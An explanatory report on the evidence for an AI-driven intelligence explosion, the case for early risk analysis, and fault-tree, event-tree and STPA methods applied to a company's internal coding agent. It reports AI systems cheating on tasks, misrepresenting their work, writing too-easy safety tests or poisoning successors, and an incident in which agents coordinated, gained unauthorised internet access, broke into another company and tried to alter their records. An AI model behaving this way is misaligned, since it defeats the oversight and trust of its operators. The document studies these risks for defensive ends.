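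To calibrate the model, Tadepalli used published estimates of efficiency progress and inferred capability from time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. To make the inference, he also had to assume how common very long tasks are in AI research. Returns must be above 1 for both kinds of progress. He estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

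An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is not a forecast, because the model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what they need for experiments and training, so the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu examined cannot stop an explosion in the model. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest rate and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%.

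### Processes that take time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Their 17-month calculation leaves out the delay. In it, the third doubling of software efficiency takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, so from the third onwards, each doubling takes less time than a three-month training run.

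A company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to train a model of a given ability faster. Forethought concludes that delays and limits on experiments would slow an explosion but that workarounds could plausibly allow it to happen anyway. Nobody has tested how much the workarounds would help.

### Would the growth last?

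Thorstad's argument does not depend on any single friction being decisive. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, describes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth usually runs into limits. A well-known 1960 model of world population, extended along its accelerating curve, gave an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

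Thorstad finds the philosophical arguments for sustained growth weak. Chalmers had used the example of Alan Turing to defend the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers wrote that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

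These objections work well against Bostrom's curve but less well against Chan and colleagues' claim. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and claim only that years of progress could happen in months before then. Such a burst could end far short of what Thorstad calls a singularity and still be too fast for governments to follow. But Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to this smaller claim, and the estimates of r do not meet it, because most of their intervals include 1.

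Thorstad's most specific argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR has since published one, the time horizon. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizons of the best systems at first doubled about every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

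But the inputs also grew exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, for a combined 12- to 15-fold annual increase. Doubling every seven months is a 3.3-fold increase a year, far less than the growth in inputs, as Thorstad would expect, but doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase, which keeps up with that growth. His point about diminishing performance therefore holds for the older trend but not the recent one.

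Walsh made a related case in 2016, and some of his arguments have held up better than others. He thought one of the strongest was that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at learning. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition, he observed, but people had made every improvement to the algorithms. That is no longer quite true. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered ways to cut the training time of a language model by 1%, though a gain of that size is far from runaway growth.

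Walsh also argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog would not play chess even if it thought faster. Tadepalli makes the same point by distinguishing capability from efficiency, but his model shows that an explosion could still happen if capability also improves. Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is just one place on a spectrum that starts with the cockroach. But human intelligence matters to the feedback loop only because AI must reach the level of the people who now do AI research before it can replace them.

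Walsh's remaining worry is that intelligence may have limits and that some problems are too hard for any computer. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether these limits are close to human ability or far beyond it.

Other sceptics accept rapid technical progress but doubt that it would change the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which they expect to take decades. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey consistent with this view, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. But an AI company could use its own systems for research even if adoption elsewhere were slow, so the argument applies mainly to an explosion's economic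 effects. Slow adoption could also slow the feedback loop indirectly, because companies that earn too little from customers cannot keep buying chips.

### What the companies have measured

Most evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from AI companies, each of which chooses what to count.

| Who reports | What they measured | Result | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
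| Anthropic | Share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own productivity gain | About fourfold | Cunningham and colleagues |
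| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that runs AI for internal coding | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| METR | Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4- to 2-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. A company could let AI write four-fifths of its code and gain little if its researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try. OpenAI's 100-fold increase has no stated starting point, so it could describe a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its R&D work AI had completed. People also misjudge their own productivity. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues measured the work of experienced open-source programmers and found that AI tools had made them less productive.

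Tests of AI systems' research ability give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. In one comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched the human researchers. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete.

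Whole research projects are a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, but they suggest why AI could write a large share of the code without producing an equally large share of successful research.

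METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, are the nearest thing to an outside measure. But METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks do not allow reliable measurements above 16 hours. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend well past that point and get tasks of several months by mid-2028. Their result depends heavily on the trend they choose. A horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would grow to about 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or four years of full-time work, if it doubled every three months, but to only about 230 hours, or less than six weeks of work, if it doubled every seven months.

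### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues turned figures like these into a test of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. It would do so if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index's past relationship with computing power gives a value of about 6.5 for the third quantity. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

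In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain was about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's survey would give only 2% to 4% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be getting stronger.

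This is the best available answer to whether an intelligence explosion has begun, but it depends on inputs that the paper calls very uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Changing only that figure roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% from Anthropic's staff. The 9% is also an average since February 2025, so the value for the latest models could be higher.

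Even a clear pass would not mean the acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of its own development than with others. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up while that process gets cheaper, then slows once nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other. They call this a growth spurt, and a company in the middle of one could see the same rising figures as a company at the start of an explosion.

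### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as "one of the most severe and urgent AI risks", though this does not mean they expected an explosion to happen. In 16 of the interviews, participants raised doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

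The sample cannot represent the field. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. It found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through personal recommendations and an AI safety training programme. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude helped to sort participants by their views. Field and colleagues present the interviews as a way to understand the reasons behind different opinions and make no claim about a consensus.

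The sharpest division was between company researchers and academics. Most of those at companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one said colleagues who raise the subject risk being treated as crackpots. Both groups have incentives that could bias them. Companies need investors and attract employees who already believe in rapid progress, while academics earn respect by criticising.

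The two groups agreed more about which part of research would be hard for AI. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. All these interviews took place before most of the increases that the companies reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

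Forecasts are just as divided. In surveys from 2016 that Thorstad cites, the typical AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about the middle of the century. Cunningham and colleagues report two newer forecasts. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because an AI system could build its own successor but take as long as people do now.

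## Why would a warning about the future call for risk analysis now?

Researchers who take the warning of an intelligence explosion seriously think it would be a mistake to wait for better evidence before analysing the risks, although forecasters disagree so much that waiting can seem sensible. These researchers give five separate reasons, often without distinguishing them. A reader can accept some and reject others, and several hold even if no explosion comes.

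| Reason | Claim | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Safeguards take years to build, and an explosion might take months | Partly. Very fast progress without an explosion could also leave too little time |
| Causation | AI systems that help to build their successors can pass on their faults | No. AI only has to help build AI |
| Evidence | Failures of present systems are the only direct observations anyone has | No, but lessons about future systems require findings that carry over |
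| Stakes | A small chance of a very large loss justifies a modest cost | Partly. There must be some credible route to catastrophe, and an explosion is one |
| Shared remedies | Monitoring, incident reporting and audits help in either case | No |

### An older case with new facts

Most of the case for analysing risks now was made before the recent evidence. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. The paper was a 2023 preprint that *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and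 ethical use. They also wanted rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches stated capabilities and relax if progress is slow. People who disagree about timelines could agree on such rules in advance.

In 2024 the case rested mostly on prediction. Bengio and colleagues described existing systems as having limited autonomy and mentioned AI's help with AI research only briefly. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues could report that staff at leading companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some staff hand over all their coding. Seven of the later paper's 22 authors had also signed the 2024 paper, so its warning is partly an update by people who were already worried.

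Chan and colleagues group the dangers of an intelligence explosion into three classes:

- AI capabilities could grow faster than society can respond. Defences against cyber attacks might keep pace, because attackers and defenders both work at the speed of software. Defences against biological attacks might not. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.
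- People could lose oversight and control. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. More capable systems might then keep running outside their operators' computers, where nobody could easily stop them.
- Checks on power could erode. States, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state that expected a rival to pull ahead might also attack first.

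The impacts of a technological singularity are uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. AI could also speed up safety research. Analysing AI systems helps most with the risk of losing control of them. It helps less with the erosion of checks on power, which depends more on who owns the systems and which laws bind the owners.

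### Safeguards that take longer than the warning

Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so work that begins only after dangerous capabilities arrive will finish too late. They want governments to prepare these safeguards in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges.

A timeline with invented but plausible numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a safeguard takes 30 months: 12 to analyse how the systems fail, 12 to design the remedy and pass a law, and 6 to hire and train inspectors. Suppose also that people need the safeguard 12 months after convincing signs of an explosion appear. That 12-month gap would fit Chan and colleagues' conditional estimate of 17 months from full automation to a tenfold pace, if governments took the first five months to recognise what was happening.

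| Work finished before the signs appear | Work left | Warning period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 12 months | 18 months late |
| Analysis | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months late |
| Analysis, plus company reporting that reveals the signs 6 months sooner | 18 months | 18 months | Just in time |
| Analysis, design and legislation | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months early |

In this example, early analysis is not enough by itself. It helps more if it includes measuring how far AI has taken over AI research, because it then lengthens the warning as well as shortening the remaining work. The result also depends on the safeguard, since work on a new inspectorate must begin before the signs appear, whereas a software fix that takes two months can wait for them.

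*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, considers the objection that people could leave this work to later, more capable AI. On this view, superintelligence will either escape human control, so that no other preparation matters, or do what people want, so that it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand today has limited value. They also see little to gain from preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they identify several conditions under which waiting fails.

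Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that came later. Risk analysis of AI systems that do AI research is also needed before AI can reliably do it. Companies already use these systems, and nobody can safely ask an AI system to settle whether people should trust it. Chan and colleagues describe the reliable use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem.

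Other opportunities close early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, about 60 years after the last significant one. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

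Finally, some processes do not speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the advances of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after the results of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

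To finish a safeguard in 12 months instead of 30, AI would have to make the whole process 2.5 times as fast. But if ten of the 30 months consist of notice periods, negotiation and training that AI cannot shorten, it would have to do the other 20 months of work in two months, a tenfold speed-up.

The argument holds even without an intelligence explosion, as long as AI progress does not slow sharply. If the time horizons of AI systems kept doubling every three months, they would grow about a thousandfold in the 30 months a government spent building its safeguard. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about 20-fold. Rules designed around today's systems would then apply to very different ones.

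Others think superintelligence is so far off that the work can wait. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) replies that safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI itself. This is possible, but nobody knows how long either will take. He tells people who expect a slow transition that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. That rule gives no guidance on how many resources to commit, since every technology has a worst case and nobody can prepare for all of them.

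### Faults that pass to the next system

In the lead-time argument, present systems are a source of warning, but they may also be a cause of what follows. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". If an intelligence explosion starts from software, systems like these are its first stage.

Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a company asks such a system to write the tests that decide whether its next model is safe, and the system writes tests that are too easy. The next model passes with an unnoticed fault, then helps build the model after it. Chan and colleagues also consider deliberate interference, in which a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could "poison" the development of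 its successors.

Whether faults would build up depends on how much of a fault each system passes on. After five generations, a fault would shrink to about a third of its original size if each system passed on 80% of it, but grow to about 2.5 times that size if each made it 20% worse. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how much is passed on, and there are reasons to think many faults would fade. Engineers still check much of the work, each new model learns from data its predecessor did not affect, and companies have a commercial reason to remove faults that customers notice. A fault in the testing is more worrying because it also hides other faults.

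Faults can spread from one AI model to the next without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would leave less time to stop them. Suppose engineers need two months to find a particular fault. If a new model appears every three months, they can find the fault before the next model is finished, but if one appears every two weeks, about four successors will already exist by the time they find it.

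Analysts who follow the causal argument should examine a company's internal coding agent before a translation app. The agent may affect every later system the company builds, even if it has no customers. A serious fault in the translation app may harm its users, but the app has no part in building the next model.

### The only observations available

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any estimate of its dangers has to rest on other evidence, above all on how current AI systems fail.

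This evidence has improved since 2024, when Bengio and colleagues listed dangers known only from theory or laboratory experiments, such as AI systems exploiting weaknesses in their shutdown mechanisms. Chan and colleagues can cite an event outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 internal agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

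One such event cannot show that more capable systems would escape human control. It should change an estimate of that danger only to the extent that the event was more likely to happen if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that oversight will fail as AI improves, and that a break-in like this had an 80% chance of happening if that is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The analyst should then raise the 10% to about 18%. Someone who thought the break-in equally likely in both cases should not change the estimate.

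A clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a system may show it in a slightly different setting or after further improvement. For example, if a test detects 60% of the systems with a certain capability and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that a system has the capability only from 10% to about 4%.

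Reports of failures are also incomplete evidence. To estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, analysts need the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Only the companies have those figures, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want them to report incidents involving internal systems.

The argument from evidence needs no assumption about the singularity when it concerns risks that current systems already pose. If an AI agent has broken into a company's computers, the company needs to know how it happened. Extending the argument to the risks of far more capable AI also requires that findings about today's systems apply to it, which is a separate and harder question.

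### A small chance of a very large loss

Charles Jones, the economist whose model of innovation underlies the growth equation, has tried to put a price on the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to one life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth, for each person:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

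Removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of national output each year, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of output a year made sense, even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

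Risk analysis costs much less than that. If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme of tests and audits costing a total of $20 per person would pay for itself by lowering each person's risk of death by two in a million. If the original risk is 1%, the programme would have to remove one part in 5,000 of it.

But the 1% is a rough estimate. A report in the Indian newspaper DT Next describes Jones's inputs on the danger of AI as "estimates, or guesstimates", and Jones admitted that the question had first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics. Some people who stress the long term don't rely on even a rough figure. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) reports their view that AI deserves attention as long as there is "some nonzero probability" that it could kill everyone.

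In that form, the argument can justify almost anything. If someone invents a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is eight lives, or $80 million at Jones's value of $10 million per life. Anyone can invent a hundred such scenarios, and the same reasoning would justify spending billions of dollars on them.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, disputes the probability. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. The strength of this objection depends on how likely each step is. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of about 3%, which is higher than the 1% in Jones's calculation. Five steps with a 10% chance each give one in 100,000. At that probability, the $20 programme would have to remove a fifth of the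 risk to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from analysis. Multiplying the probabilities also gives the chance of only one route to disaster, and there may be others.

A better reply to the objection that the probabilities are invented is that analysis can improve them. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion if a particular danger is real. A government puts the chance that it is real at 0.5%. The expected loss is $50 million, so the government should not buy the safeguard. Now suppose a study could reveal for certain whether the danger is real. The government would then buy the safeguard only if the danger was real, avoiding the $50 million expected loss at an expected cost of $0.5 million. The study is therefore worth up to $49.5 million.

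Real studies are less reliable. If this one detected a real danger only 20% of the time, its value would fall to $9.9 million. If it also raised a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no danger, it would be worth about $4.9 million, which can still be more than it costs.

This reply still needs a starting probability. At one in a billion, even a perfect study would be worth only about $10. The reply also assumes that the government would act on the result, because information that changes no decision has no value here. But it does separate AI from the invented stories, because people can test AI systems that exist. Companies can also measure how much of their research AI does and how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations. The stakes argument therefore supports measurement more strongly than it supports expensive restrictions, at least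 while the probabilities remain so uncertain.

### Measures that both camps can support

The four arguments so far depend on people caring about a future they may not believe in. Another approach is to look for measures that are worthwhile either way. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides AI experts into "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on AI that could transform the world. He suggests that the two groups could work together on encouraging AI researchers to care about their effects on society, on technical research that makes any AI safer, and on public policy. For instance, in 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published a list of problems that lead AI systems to cause unintended harm. They described near-term systems, but Amodei said that the problems mattered equally for long-term AI, and people in both camps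 praised the list.

Policy can have lasting benefits too. Lawyers who study today's AI learn technical details that they will need later, and governments that hire AI experts can also use them later. Baum advises starting with near-term problems because they attract more support. He also hopes that some people concerned about present harms will come to care about future generations. The near-term measures can be worthwhile even if nobody does, though critics who think singularity warnings distract from present harms may regard this approach as a recruitment strategy.

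Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that researchers focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term concerns each have reasons to use the other group's work. Research directions, policies and partnerships established now could shape long-term outcomes. People who work on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms could benefit from the long-term group's forecasting and contingency planning.

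The division between near-term and long-term concerns is partly a confusion. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separates the capabilities of AI from its impacts, because a system that exists today can have effects that last for decades. For example, a company's AI research agents have present-day capabilities, but their largest effects may come through the systems they help to build.

The two camps can support the same measures without first settling their disagreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure for different reasons. For example, both camps could support incident reporting. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, a report helps the victim repair the damage and other companies prevent the same attack. It also shows people who fear a loss of control how the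 agent got out. Audits and monitoring can serve both groups too. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions.

Some measures serve mainly one of these purposes. Correcting racial bias in software that assesses criminals matters to the people it affects, but does little to keep research agents under control. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Those figures would help estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, but would do little for people harmed by a biased algorithm. Both camps can start with the measures they share, but they would still have to decide how to divide a limited budget after that.

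The measures would also do different amounts of harm if no intelligence explosion comes. Reporting and audits take staff time and may expose trade secrets. Powers to pause AI research could delay medical treatments, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. A pause is therefore harder than an audit to justify to people who doubt the warning.

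Even where both camps support the same measure, the warning affects what it should cover. A reporting law that dealt only with harm to customers could reasonably cover only products on sale. The prospect of an intelligence explosion is a reason to extend the law to the systems that companies use internally for AI research, before those systems do most of that research.

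## How is the risk of an AI system in use analysed?

A company's internal coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, makes a good example of how to analyse a system in use. The analysis can follow seven steps:

1. Describe the system, its permissions and its setting.
2. List the hazards.
3. Trace the paths from each hazard to harm.
4. Estimate how likely each path is and how bad the harm would be.
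5. Judge how well the safeguards work.
6. Decide whether to use the system, restrict it or add safeguards.
7. Repeat the analysis after any important change.

Steps 2 to 4 answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have worked this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best methods, although regulators already ask AI companies to use such methods.

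### Describing the system and listing its hazards

Jackson and colleagues study the whole AI system, including the model, its tools and the software around it, because the same model might do little harm in a chat window but a great deal with a password to the company's servers. For the coding agent, the description should cover which files it can read or change, whether it can reach the internet, which passwords it holds, who approves its work, how many copies run at once and how people would stop it.

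The leading AI companies have relied on expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts to list hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found no systematic method in their published safety frameworks. In an informal discussion, people may list only the hazards they have already heard about.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more orderly search. Analysts go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of society it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm. They consider harm from both skill and incompetence. A skilled coding agent might find a way round a restriction, while an incompetent one might delete a live database that it mistook for a test copy. Considering both is useful because people who worry about superintelligence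 might overlook the deletion, and people used to ordinary software faults might overlook the evasion.

Even an orderly search for scenarios misses some. Jackson and colleagues note that when analysts cover some but not all possible scenarios, their total may be only a lower bound on the risk. A company can use a lower bound to help it choose between two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

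### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

Engineers have several techniques for tracing paths to harm. Three of them would find different problems in the same coding agent.

A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works backwards. Analysts write an unwanted "top event" at the top, such as secret code leaving the company, and ask what could cause it. They join the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. Suppose the company has a monitor, which is a program that watches the agent, and a filter that blocks connections to the outside. The tree might then read:

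leak = agent attempts it AND monitor misses it AND (filter has a wrong setting OR agent holds a valid password)

Analysts can use the tree to work out the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the leak, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two, each with three failures. But if the monitor and the filter run on the same server, a crash of that server disables both, and an attempt during the crash is enough to cause a leak. A simple list of safeguards would show two defences where the company really has one. Fault trees are good at exposing this kind of weakness.

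An *event tree* runs forwards from one event, such as an attempted leak, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. It can therefore show outcomes that a fault tree for the leak leaves out. For example, the monitor may miss an attempt that the filter then blocks. Nothing leaks, but anyone who reviews the attempt will have evidence that the monitor is faulty. An event tree can also cover what happens after a leak, such as whether staff notice it within an hour or a month.

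Engineers often combine event trees and fault trees. The event tree gives the order of events, and a fault tree for each safeguard gives the chance that the safeguard fails. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes the "bow-tie", a diagram with the causes of one central event on the left and its consequences on the right.

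These techniques suit the equipment around an AI model better than the model itself. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network in this way. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This is why "agent attempts it" is a single box in the fault tree above, with no boxes beneath it.

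*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is based on the idea that a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed, so analysts look for failures of control rather than broken parts. As Mylius describes it, they first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map which people, teams and programs control which processes. Next they ask how each control action could become unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause that.

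A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows how each could occur when an engineer gives the coding agent permission to change live software.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The agent cannot install an urgent security repair |
| Someone takes it when it causes harm | The engineer approves 50 changes at once, and one of them is dangerous |
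| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer approves a change before the tests have finished |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Permission meant for an hour stays in force for a month |

Nothing has broken in any of these cases. Analysts could add them to a fault tree only if they had already thought of them, while STPA requires them to look for such cases. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pilot published by the company that ran it.

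STPA also lets analysts choose what counts as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), which describes a method for checking AI ethics, includes the loss of fairness and of reputation, so STPA can also serve people concerned about present harms. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the AI model, a report issued with unresolved errors and a system description that someone has tampered with. These hazards will matter more as companies hand safety work to AI.

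STPA does not estimate probabilities, so analysts who find a hundred unsafe control actions still need another method to decide which to fix first.

### A worked example

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying three quantities: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. The example below applies this method to the coding agent, using only invented numbers.

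The company runs the agent 10,000 times a month, or 120,000 times a year. One run in 10,000 attempts an unauthorised action. Monitoring misses 10% of the attempts, and containment fails in 5% of those:

120,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.06 serious events a year

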